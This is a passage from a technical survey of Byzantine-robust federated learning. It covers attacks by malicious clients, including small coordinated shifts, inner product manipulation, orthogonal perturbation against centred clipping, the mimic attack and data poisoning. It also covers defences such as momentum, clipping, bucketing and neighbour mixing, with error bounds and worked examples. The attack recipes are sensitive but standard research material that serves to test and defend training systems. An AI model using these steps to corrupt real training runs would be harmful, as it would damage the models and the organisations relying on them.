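The plain average dilutes the attack, because 80% of the clients contribute no shift. Krum returns one client's update, so if it picks an attacker, the model receives the whole shift. The trimmed mean in this test averaged the 60% of values nearest the median. The attackers' values pull the median up by about $0.32\sigma$, so the server discards mostly low values, which are honest. Bulyan can raise the attackers' share before it trims. If all ten attackers survive its first stage, they make up ten of 31 updates instead of ten of 51.

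Another test by Baruch and colleagues supports this explanation. When every client shifted its parameters and no defence was used, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 28.4% at $z = 0.5$ and 20.9% at $z = 1$. These accuracies are close to those for the trimmed mean and Krum.

Averaging is still a bad choice for the server, because a single client can control the average. The attackers would not have to know which rule the server uses. Baruch and colleagues suggest that one attacker could send a large vector to attack the average while the others send the small shift. A robust rule would discard the large vector but accept the small shifts.

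Krum's accuracy fell by 33% with only 5% of clients Byzantine. The same attack did less harm on MNIST, even with 12 attackers and $z = 1.5$, probably because clients agree more closely on an easy task and $\sigma$ is smaller. Baruch and colleagues say in the published abstract that the attack works if the variance between honest gradients is high enough.

That condition explains how the attack can succeed without contradicting the older theorems. With 51 clients, ten of them attackers, Krum's proof requires the gradient to be about 20 times as long as the noise in an honest update, which is unlikely with ordinary batches. According to the review summary that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting.

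### Why the shifts add up

A single shift of $1\sigma$ does little harm, since honest clients are often off by that much. But honest errors have different signs in different rounds and mostly cancel. Over $T$ rounds, random errors of size $\sigma$ add up to about $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma$, while a constant shift of $b\sigma$ adds up to $bT\sigma$. With $b = 0.5$, after 10,000 rounds the random errors add up to about $100\sigma$ and the shift to $5{,}000\sigma$.

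Özfatura and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the shift every round. The attackers' vectors were as far from the honest mean as before, but training with a trimmed mean now converged normally. In the ordinary attack, the shift keeps a consistent direction without the attackers planning it, because the pattern of standard deviations across parameters changes slowly. Özfatura and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the shifts in consecutive rounds, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

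A bowl-shaped loss shows where such training ends. Let $L(w) = \tfrac{\mu}{2} w^2$, so the slope is $\mu w$, and suppose the attackers raise every aggregate by $b\sigma$. The server stops moving where

$$\mu w + b\sigma = 0, \qquad \text{that is, at } w = -\frac{b\sigma}{\mu}, \quad \text{with a loss of } \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{2\mu} .$$

Training stalls at a point where the true gradient still has size $b\sigma$, so the model has not reached a critical point. The loss curve is flat, though, and an operator would probably say that training had converged. El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack could leave a model in a poor local minimum, where the gradient is zero. With small, repeated changes, the attackers have to keep altering their updates, and honest training would resume if they left.

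### Reversing the step near convergence

A small step lowers the loss only if the server's aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient $g$, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. In Xie and colleagues' inner product manipulation, the attackers try to make this product negative by sending $-\varepsilon$ times the average of the honest updates, for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

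Xie and colleagues propose that an aggregation rule $F$ should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if $\langle g, \mathbb{E}F\rangle \ge 0$, where $g$ is the true gradient. They argue that limiting the distance between the aggregate and $g$ is not enough, because near convergence $g$ may be shorter than that distance. They do not dispute the earlier proofs. Blanchard and colleagues' $(\alpha, f)$-resilience already requires a positive inner product, but their proof that Krum meets this requirement applies only while the gradient is large compared with the noise.

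Their theorem for the coordinate-wise median concerns the largest minority of attackers, $n = 2f + 1$. Let the honest values for each parameter have a variance of at least $\sigma^2$. If

$$\max_j |g_j| \ <\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}} ,$$

then the attackers can choose updates for which $\langle g, \mathbb{E}F\rangle < 0$. With 25 clients and 12 attackers, the right side is $\sigma/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29\sigma$. Once every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than that, the average step can go uphill.

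The proof treats each parameter separately. If the parameter's gradient $g$ is positive, the 12 attackers all send values below the lowest honest value, so the median, the 13th lowest of 25, is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues use a bound from statistics to show that this value is on average at least $0.29\sigma$ below $g$, so its average is negative if $g < 0.29\sigma$. In their small example, three honest clients send $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send $-4$ and $-2$, which makes the median $-0.1$.

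The theorem is stated for noise of any shape, which is too broad. Suppose each honest value is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Then $g = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 31.6$, so the condition holds easily. But no honest value is negative, so 12 attackers among 25 clients cannot make the median negative. For normal noise, the condition is stricter than necessary. The smallest of 13 normal values lies on average $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the median well before the gradient shrinks to $0.29\sigma$. With only five attackers, the median would be the eighth smallest of 20 honest values, about $0.31\sigma$ below the mean.

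Either way, the protection fails when training is nearly finished, because the gradient shrinks and the noise from random batches does not.

Against Krum, the attackers have to send a small reversed vector, because Krum does not select distant ones. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send $-0.1$. The attackers' score of 0.0244 is lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, so Krum returns $-0.1$, although the honest mean is about 0.22. Xie and colleagues also prove a general result for $n = 2f+3$, but it requires more than $2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2 + 2$ honest clients, which means more than 884 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

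In practice the attack worked with far fewer. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and began the attack after honest training had made some progress. With 12 attackers, the median failed at both $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed for $\varepsilon$ up to 1 but withstood $\varepsilon = 10$. Attackers who did not know which rule the server used could therefore have chosen 0.1 to defeat either one.

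Xie and colleagues also explain why earlier tests did not reveal the problem. Blanchard and colleagues tried a reversed gradient, but scaled it up so much that Krum rejected it. In Yin and colleagues' tests, attackers swapped digit labels, which probably put their values on both sides of the honest ones. But Xie and colleagues' own tests used nearly as many attackers as the rules are designed to tolerate, so they provide little evidence about a federation with one or two.

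### What a server loses by forgetting earlier rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no improvement to the median or Krum can fully solve this problem if the server treats each round separately. Their theorem applies to every algorithm whose output stays the same when the updates within each round change places among the clients. If a share $\delta$ of clients is Byzantine, there is a loss with curvature $\mu$ on which any such algorithm ends with

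$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)] - L^* \ =\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right),$$

however long it trains. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a whole honest gradient, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".

Two hypothetical federations of 100 clients show how this happens. In the first, every client is honest and sends a gradient of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 1. In the second, 80 honest clients always send 0, so the true gradient is 0, but 20 Byzantine clients send just enough 10s each round to imitate the first federation. The server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s in both cases, so it must respond the same way to both and will be wrong in at least one.

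A server that knows which client sent each value can tell the honest federation from the attacked one. In the honest federation, different clients send the 10s in different rounds, so every client averages about 1 over 50 rounds. In the attacked federation, 80 clients average exactly 0 and the attackers average about 5.

The theorem shows that a bad case exists, not that every training run will fail. Its error also shrinks if the clients use larger batches, because larger batches reduce $\sigma^2$. The theorem assumes that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if attackers can control different clients in each round, the limit applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues' threat model allows this, and they chose the Byzantine clients at random, so a defence based on history is not guaranteed to withstand every attack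 they considered.

### Averaging each client's gradients over time

The server does not need to keep a record of every client. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a momentum vector, a running average of its own gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t , \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1 .$$

The gradient from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$ in this average. If the noise in different rounds is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the weights enter squared, and after many rounds

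$$\operatorname{Var}(m_t) = (1-\beta)^2\left(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \dots\right)\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, the variance falls to $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$ of its original value and the standard deviation to about 0.23 of its original value. At $\beta = 0.99$, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07 of its original value.

Momentum reduces the spread of honest updates but not a constant shift, so an attacker who keeps sending a shift of $1\sigma$ is now more than four standard deviations from the honest mean, where a robust rule can recognise it. To stay hidden, the attacker must reduce the shift to about $0.23\sigma$, which makes the final error on the bowl-shaped loss about 19 times smaller. In Xie and colleagues' theorem for 12 attackers among 25 clients, the threshold falls from $0.29\sigma$ to about $0.07\sigma$.

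The averaging has to happen on the clients, before the server aggregates their updates. If the server applies momentum to its aggregates instead, the clients' updates are as noisy as before, and the attackers' shift passes through unchanged. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) with the first experiments showing that client momentum helps against both attacks.

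A drawback of momentum is that $m_t$ includes old gradients, which were computed at old parameters. The average age of the gradients in $m_t$ is nine rounds at $\beta = 0.9$ and 99 rounds at $\beta = 0.99$. A larger $\beta$ brings the honest clients' vectors closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance these two effects in their proof by setting $\beta = \sqrt{1 - 24\eta C}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. This gives $\beta = 0.87$ for $\eta C = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$ for $\eta C = 0.001$.

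Both convergence proofs lower the learning rate and raise $\beta$ as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. The honest vectors then move ever closer together, which is how the error can go to zero despite the attackers. With a fixed $\beta$, some noise remains for them to use. In Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n + \delta\right)} .$$

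If ten of 100 clients are Byzantine, the bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training takes 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound, ignoring constants. A variant that corrects for the age of the gradients improves the dependence on $T$ from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested their method, resilient averaging of momentums, with five Byzantine clients out of 25 on CIFAR-10 and five out of 15 on MNIST. Without momentum, attacks could badly damage training, especially the one from Baruch and colleagues. With momentum ($\beta = 0.99$), the rules that met the definition of resilient averaging came close to the accuracy of training without attackers under all four attacks tested. Momentum alone was not enough, since on CIFAR-10 a rule that did not meet the definition did equally badly with and without it.

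These results apply better to a federation of hospitals than to one of phones. A hospital can keep its momentum vector from round to round, but a phone that takes part once can send only a single gradient. A phone selected again after hundreds of rounds would have a momentum vector based on outdated parameters.

### Clipping around the previous result

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping. If $v$ is the previous round's aggregate and $\tau$ is the greatest distance from $v$ that the server allows an update, the rule is

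$$F = v + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right).$$

In the earlier example with seven clients, the five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two attackers each send $-10$. If $v = 1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, each attacker counts as $-0.3$ relative to $v$. The result is $1 + (0.2 - 0.6)/7 \approx 0.94$. It would be the same if the attackers sent $-1{,}000$ instead of $-10$.

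Centred clipping uses information from earlier rounds but does not track individual clients, so the limit on forgetful algorithms also applies to it. Karimireddy and colleagues confirmed this in a test without momentum, where Baruch and colleagues' attack considerably reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10. With momentum, centred clipping performed best of the rules they compared and almost as well as training without attackers. They used 25 clients, with 11 attackers for inner product manipulation and five for the other attacks.

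Özfatura and colleagues showed that attackers can use the reference point too. The server broadcasts its model every round, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can work out $v$ from the change in the parameters. In their relocated orthogonal perturbation, the attackers do the following:

1. They take a vector of ones and remove the part that points along the recent direction of training, which leaves a direction at right angles to it.
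2. They scale this perturbation to a length of 1.
3. They add it to $v$ and send the result.

With $\tau = 1$, the server does not shorten the attackers' vectors. Honest vectors may lie further from $v$ because they contain new gradients. Clipping also ignores the direction of a difference, so it treats a sideways push the same as a useful one. Momentum helps the attackers because it makes the direction of training change slowly, which keeps the sideways direction nearly the same from round to round. With $\beta = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the cosine similarity with the previous aggregate was 0.75 for the attackers' vectors and only 0.3 for the honest average.

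When five of the 25 clients were attackers, with $\beta = 0.99$ and centred clipping, the attack reduced accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy fell by only 5% to 7%. The attack also reduced accuracy with the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

Part of the damage may come from the settings. Özfatura and colleagues used radii of 0.1 and 1 at every level of momentum, but Karimireddy and colleagues recommend shrinking the radius in proportion to $1-\beta$, because the honest updates get closer together as momentum increases. The tests also don't contradict the convergence theorems, because Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula gives a curvature limit of about 0.008 for a momentum of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, which is probably far too low for a neural network.

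Choosing $\tau$ is also difficult. Farhadkhani and colleagues call centred clipping impractical because the server has to know the noise level in advance. In their tests with $\beta = 0.99$, centred clipping resisted Baruch and colleagues' attack but did much worse against attackers who only swapped labels.

Özfatura and colleagues propose a defense that makes the reference point harder to predict. Their server divides the clients into partly random groups, clips one group's average at a time, and uses each result as the reference for the next group. With $\beta = 0.9$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to that of training without attackers. They did not test the defense against attacks redesigned to counter it.

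### Attacks and guarantees since 2025

Researchers still use both 2019 attacks as standard tests. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, includes them among its four attacks. But the attackers in recent experiments adapt to momentum. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), they compute their vectors from the honest clients' momentum instead of raw gradients, and choose the scale that moves the server's aggregate furthest from the honest average. This is a fairer test, because an attacker who still sized the shift to the noise of a single gradient would be easy to spot.

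One response is to average the gradients twice. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies momentum to the momentum vector, which cuts the noise variance left after the first average by up to half. At $\beta = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.23 to 0.16 of its original value. A single momentum of about 0.95 would reduce the noise as much, with gradients of about the same average age, so the second average does not remove the trade-off between noise and delay.

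Other researchers have changed what the server does with the aggregate. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* combines client momentum and robust aggregation with a server step of limited length. Attackers can then influence the step's direction but cannot push its length past the limit. In experiments with image classifiers and a small, 38-million-parameter language model, this method performed better under attack than the versions of SGD tested. The paper compares its guarantee with two earlier ones for normalised steps. The 2024 guarantee assumes that all honest clients draw data from the same distribution, while the other earlier guarantee and the paper's own, both from 2026, allow their data to differ.

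When clients hold different data, however, the newer guarantees no longer ensure that the gradient approaches zero. Momentum averages out differences between clients' gradients that change from round to round, such as the noise from random batches. But if one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their gradients will keep differing in the same way however long each hospital averages them, and attackers can hide malicious updates within that difference too.

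## How much error is unavoidable when clients hold different data?

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter $w$. For eight of them, $w = 0$ fits their data best, and for the other two, $w = 1$ does. Client $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12 (w - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the value that best fits its data, and sends the exact gradient $w - a_i$ in every round. The server knows that two of the ten are Byzantine, but not which two.

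If the two clients at 1 are the attackers, the honest clients all agree, and their average loss is lowest at $w = 0$. But the attackers could also be two of the eight clients at 0, which leaves six honest clients at 0 and two at 1. Their average loss is then lowest at $2/8 = 0.25$. The server receives the same messages either way, so it ends with the same $w$. The best compromise is 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 in both cases, because any other answer is further off in one of them.

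More rounds, more data per client or momentum would not help, because these gradients contain no noise to average out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this argument in general form in their paper on bucketing. They compare a federation under attack with one where all clients are honest but a few have unusual data. If all ten clients in the example are honest, the right answer is 0.2, so a server that returns 0 to be safe ignores the data of two honest clients. Protection against attackers can therefore reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers.

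One response is to consider every group of clients that might be the honest one. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) does this for clients that train without a server. In the example, the 45 possible groups of eight have averages of 0, 0.125 or 0.25, and the midpoint, 0.125, is the best compromise.

### How the error grows with disagreement

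The unavoidable error depends on how much honest clients disagree. If the two unusual clients were at 10 instead of 1, the server would be off by at least 1.25. As before, $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients and $G^2$ limits the variance of their gradients. When the honest clients include the two at 1, this variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. At the compromise, the squared gradient of $L_H$ is $0.125^2 \approx 0.0156$, which is one twelfth of the variance. The same calculation for any $n$ and $f$ gives

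$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat w)\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac14 \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f}\, G^2$$

in at least one of the two cases. When attackers are rare, the floor is roughly proportional to both $f/n$ and $G^2$. The guarantee for $(f,\kappa)$-robust rules, $4\kappa G^2$, grows in the same way if $\kappa$ is of order $f/n$, so no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

A fixed limit $G^2$ is a strong assumption, because gradients can differ more and more as $w$ moves away from the optimum. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that it fails even for linear regression. One of their two clients has the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and the other has a constant loss. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, with a variance of $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the variance grow with the average gradient:

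$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \ \le\ G^2 + B^2\, \|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

The regression example satisfies this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, since the average gradient is $w/2$.

Under this condition, if the honest loss is smooth and strongly convex with curvature at least $\mu$, an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\, G^2 .$$

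The table gives the factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ for 100 clients. Multiplying it by $G^2/(8\mu)$ gives the lower limit on the excess loss.

| Byzantine clients | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 1$ | $B^2 = 2$ | $B^2 = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.17 | no guarantee |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 | no guarantee |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
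| Breakdown point | 50% | 33% | 25% | 10% |

With 5% Byzantine clients, $B$ hardly matters unless it is large. Near the breakdown point, the error grows without limit.

### Why a quarter of the clients can be too many

A minority can defeat every algorithm when most honest clients have no information about some part of the model. Suppose 50 of 100 clients have a flat loss and always send 0, for example because the parameter $w$ matters only for a disease their hospitals have never treated. Another 25 send updates that favor $w = 0$, and the remaining 25 send updates that favor $w = z$. If either group of 25 may be Byzantine, the server has no reason to prefer one, because the attackers are half of the informed clients even though they are only a quarter of all clients.

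Suppose the honest clients are the 25 at $z$ and the 50 with no information. Their average gradient is $(w-z)/3$, and the variance of their gradients is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23\,(w-z)^2$, exactly twice the square of that average. The condition therefore holds with $B^2 = 2$ for every $z$, so the attackers can make the distance $z$ as large as they like, and the server's error, which is at least $z/2$, has no upper limit. For general $n$ and $f$, the same construction needs $B^2 = n/f - 2$, which rearranges to the breakdown point $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$. Allouah and colleagues' own proof uses nearly flat losses instead of flat ones.

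They also prove that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule ends with an average squared gradient of at most $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds, provided $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, this bound is four times the lower limit on the squared gradient and has the same breakdown point. They know of no rule with that coefficient, so existing rules may fail at a smaller fraction of malicious clients than the theory requires.

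Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest clients, each of which held images of a single digit. One to nine Byzantine clients sent reversed gradients. Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean, each combined with the mixing step described below, all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. That threshold would fit $B^2 = 2$, but the team could estimate $G$ and $B$ only roughly for this task. Existing rules can also fail before failure is unavoidable, so the experiment does not show that every rule would have failed at that point.

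The unavoidable error disappears if one model $w$ minimizes every honest client's loss. All honest gradients are then zero at $w$, so $G = 0$, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges despite the attackers if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share and $c$ is the constant of a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust rule. They consider such a shared optimum realistic for neural networks with enough parameters to fit all the training data. But even a large network has no shared optimum if honest clients label the same input differently. The condition on $B$ is also strict. Even with $c = 1$ and 10% attackers, $B^2$ must be below 0.17, while the breakdown point only requires $B^2 < 8$.

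### Rules that ignore unusual clients

Many robust rules do much worse than the unavoidable error because they look for a typical update, and there may be no typical client. In another MNIST test without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues again made some digits rarer, but this time gave the 20 clients different digits. A plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median mostly ignored the rarer digits and reached 80.4%. Larger batches would not solve this, since the clients' gradients differ because of their data, not noise.

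An attacker can cause the same problem with the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine client copies the update of one chosen honest client. No filter can recognise the copies as malicious, because they are identical to an honest update. They make that client's data look more common than they are, so a rule that favours typical updates gives too little weight to the other clients' data.

Bucketing reduces this bias by mixing the updates first:

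1. Put the updates in random order.
2. Divide them into groups of $s$ and average each group.
3. Apply the robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose that of ten honest clients, six send 0 and four send 1. The true average is 0.4, but the median is 0. After pairing the clients at random and averaging each pair, the median of the five averages is 0.5 with probability 20/21 and 0 otherwise.

Averaging inputs in groups of $s$ divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but a single Byzantine client corrupts its group's average. If ten clients are split into groups of two, two attackers can corrupt two of the five averages, which raises the share of corrupted inputs from 20% to 40%. The group size must therefore shrink as the number of attackers grows.

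The accuracies below, in percent, are for MNIST with different data on each client. The tests with the mimic attack had 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and bucketing used groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
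| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When clients held similar data, all five rules kept at least 90% accuracy under the mimic attack, so the damage comes from copying combined with different data. The plain average did well only because the attackers sent updates that looked honest. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend in practice, also did well. But they used one large clipping radius throughout these tests, so clipping may have shortened few updates and behaved much like an average.

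### Mixing each update with its neighbours

The random draw in bucketing can produce a bad grouping in any given round. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced it with nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself, then applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed vectors.

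Suppose five honest clients send 0, three honest clients send 1 and two attackers send $-10$. The honest average is 0.375, but the median of all ten values is 0. Now suppose each value is replaced by the average of the eight values nearest to it, including itself. For every honest client, those eight are the honest values, so all eight honest updates become 0.375. The attackers' values become $-2.375$. The median is then 0.375, which equals the honest average. Bucketing the original values in random pairs would instead give a median of 0.5 in about 19% of draws and 0 in the rest.

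The attackers made this easy by sending values far from everyone else's. In general, if a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes it to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

Even for Krum and the medians, this coefficient goes to zero as attackers become rare, but the theorem gives a weaker guarantee when attackers are common. With ten attackers among 100 clients, $\kappa'$ is about $0.89(\kappa+1)$, which is an improvement only if $\kappa$ was above 8. Krum's coefficient is below 8 according to Bareilles and colleagues' formulas.

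The experiments show a larger benefit. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest clients very different mixtures of digits. They tried five attacks, including the mimic attack and tuned versions of the two attacks from 2019 that use small changes. Training without attackers reached 98.0%. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in percent, under the attack that harmed it most:

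| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing raised every rule's worst result, but it did not help against every attack. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, for example, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Each figure is the highest accuracy at any point in training, which somewhat overstates every method's performance. Even by this measure, the best combination lost 19 points under its worst attack. We cannot tell from the theory how much of that loss was unavoidable, because its bounds apply to the gradient or the training loss, not test accuracy.

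### Are arbitrary updates worse than poisoned data?

In the ten-client example, the two attackers can produce all their updates by training on data whose optimum is 1. The unavoidable error therefore applies to data poisoning as well, which leaves open what an attacker gains by writing its own updates.

Against a plain average, the gain can be unlimited, as with the logistic regression gradients that no dataset can push beyond 1. But Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, found a setting where poisoned data can do as much as false gradients. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model $\theta_i$ and a penalty ties it to the shared model $w$. Training minimises

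$$\sum_i \Bigl( L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\|w - \theta_i\|^2 \Bigr),$$

and each client sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to $w$. This gradient has no upper limit, because $\theta_i$ can be anything.

Their theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a learning method that lets any client recover its preferred model if it supplies enough data. If a client can send gradients that settle at some limit $g$ and bring the shared model to a target $w'$, then it can also choose a dataset that brings the shared model as close to $w'$ as it likes. The reverse holds too. An attacker can convert gradients into data as follows:

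1. Find the limit $g$ of the gradients that would move the shared model to $w'$.
2. Choose the personal model whose penalty has that gradient at $w'$, namely $\theta = w' - g/(2\lambda)$.
3. Label enough examples with $\theta$ for ordinary training to recover it.

For example, suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 0, and the attacker wants $w' = 1$. At $w = 1$ the honest gradients add up to $18\lambda$, so $g = -18\lambda$ and $\theta = 10$. The shared model is the average of nine 0s and one 10, which is 1. The arithmetic matches the one-client attack on an average, but the attacker now follows the protocol and lies only about its data.

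In a test on MNIST with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each, an attacker used only 2,000 made-up images to get the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. Some of these images had impossible pixel values, and a version of the attack with valid pixels required far more images. The gradient attack failed when the squared penalty was replaced with $\lambda\|w - \theta_i\|$, which limits each client's gradient to length $\lambda$.

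The equivalence excludes attacks that keep changing, and its assumptions fail for deep networks, where many parameter settings compute the same function. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply it only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed. The server in their setting also sums gradients without a robust aggregation rule.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the threats for servers that do use one. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so there are no bad critical points. If $f$ clients train on poisoned data, no algorithm based on gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

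$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} .$$

Client momentum with a trimmed mean achieves the same order of error against clients that send arbitrary updates. A server that defended only against poisoned data could therefore improve its guarantee by at most a constant factor. The number of rounds in the two results also matches if the loss has similar curvature in all directions. Otherwise there is a gap, which Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that better lower bounds will close.

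They also compare corrupting a few clients completely with corrupting a small part of every client's data. If $b$ of each client's $m$ examples are corrupt, the unavoidable error is of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of gradients between examples on the same client. Corrupting 10% of the data causes an error of about $0.1\,G^2/\mu$ if the attacker concentrates the corruption in a tenth of the clients, and about $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$ if the attacker spreads it evenly. Concentrating it does more harm when gradients vary more between clients than between examples on the same client.

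### When the model meets new examples

These comparisons concern the loss on the honest clients' training data or distributions. If each client has a fixed dataset, the expected excess loss on new examples is at most the optimisation error plus the generalisation error. The optimisation error is how far the training loss is above its minimum, and the generalisation error is how much higher the loss is on new examples than on the training data.

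In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that arbitrary updates can increase the generalisation error more than poisoned data can. They measured how much the final model's loss on any input can change when one honest client replaces a single training example. If this change is always at most $\varepsilon$, so is the expected generalisation error.

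They analyse a rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that agree most closely, judged by their variance in the most variable direction. Let $R$ be the largest possible length of an example's gradient and $m$ the number of examples per client. If the loss is convex, then under data poisoning the change after $T$ rounds is at most

$$2\eta R^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)\,m}\right),$$

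and this is the best possible bound up to a constant. If at least a third of the clients are Byzantine, arbitrary updates can replace the term $f/(n-f)$ with one of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, which is larger and grows quickly as $f$ approaches $n/2$.

The proof relies on attackers that react to what they see. Suppose five of 15 clients are Byzantine and each honest client has one example. Five honest clients always send a gradient of 1 and the other five send $-1$. If the attackers send 2, SMEA averages the ten most similar values, the five 1s and the five 2s, and gets 1.5. With a learning rate of 1, five rounds take the parameter from 0 to $-7.5$. If one honest client's example changes so that it sends 0 instead of 1, the attackers notice and send an enormous number, which SMEA discards. The server then averages the ten honest values and gets $-0.1$ in each round, so the parameter ends at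 $+0.5$, a difference of 8 from changing one example.

Data poisoners can't do this, because they choose their examples before training starts and their gradients must follow from those examples. One honest example can still change which clients SMEA averages, which is why the term $f/(n-f)$ appears. For the same 15 clients, the formula limits the change to 6. The difference between 6 and 8 is modest, and the theorem gives arbitrary updates a large advantage only in bigger federations where nearly half the clients are Byzantine.

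An attacker has no obvious motive to make training depend on one person's data in this way, but the construction shows that no better general guarantee exists for this rule. It also explains why the results of Boudou and colleagues do not contradict the earlier equivalence. An optimisation proof bounds how wrong the server's direction can be in each round, and in the worst case both kinds of attacker can mislead the server about equally. A generalisation proof compares two whole training runs on nearly identical data. The kind of attacker matters in that comparison because poisoned gradients respond smoothly to small changes, while arbitrary updates need not.

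Boudou and colleagues also construct a data distribution for which the generalisation error is proportional to this sensitivity, so the gap is not just a weakness of the proof method. In numerical tests with 15 clients, arbitrary updates caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. Nobody has proved whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine, the more realistic case.

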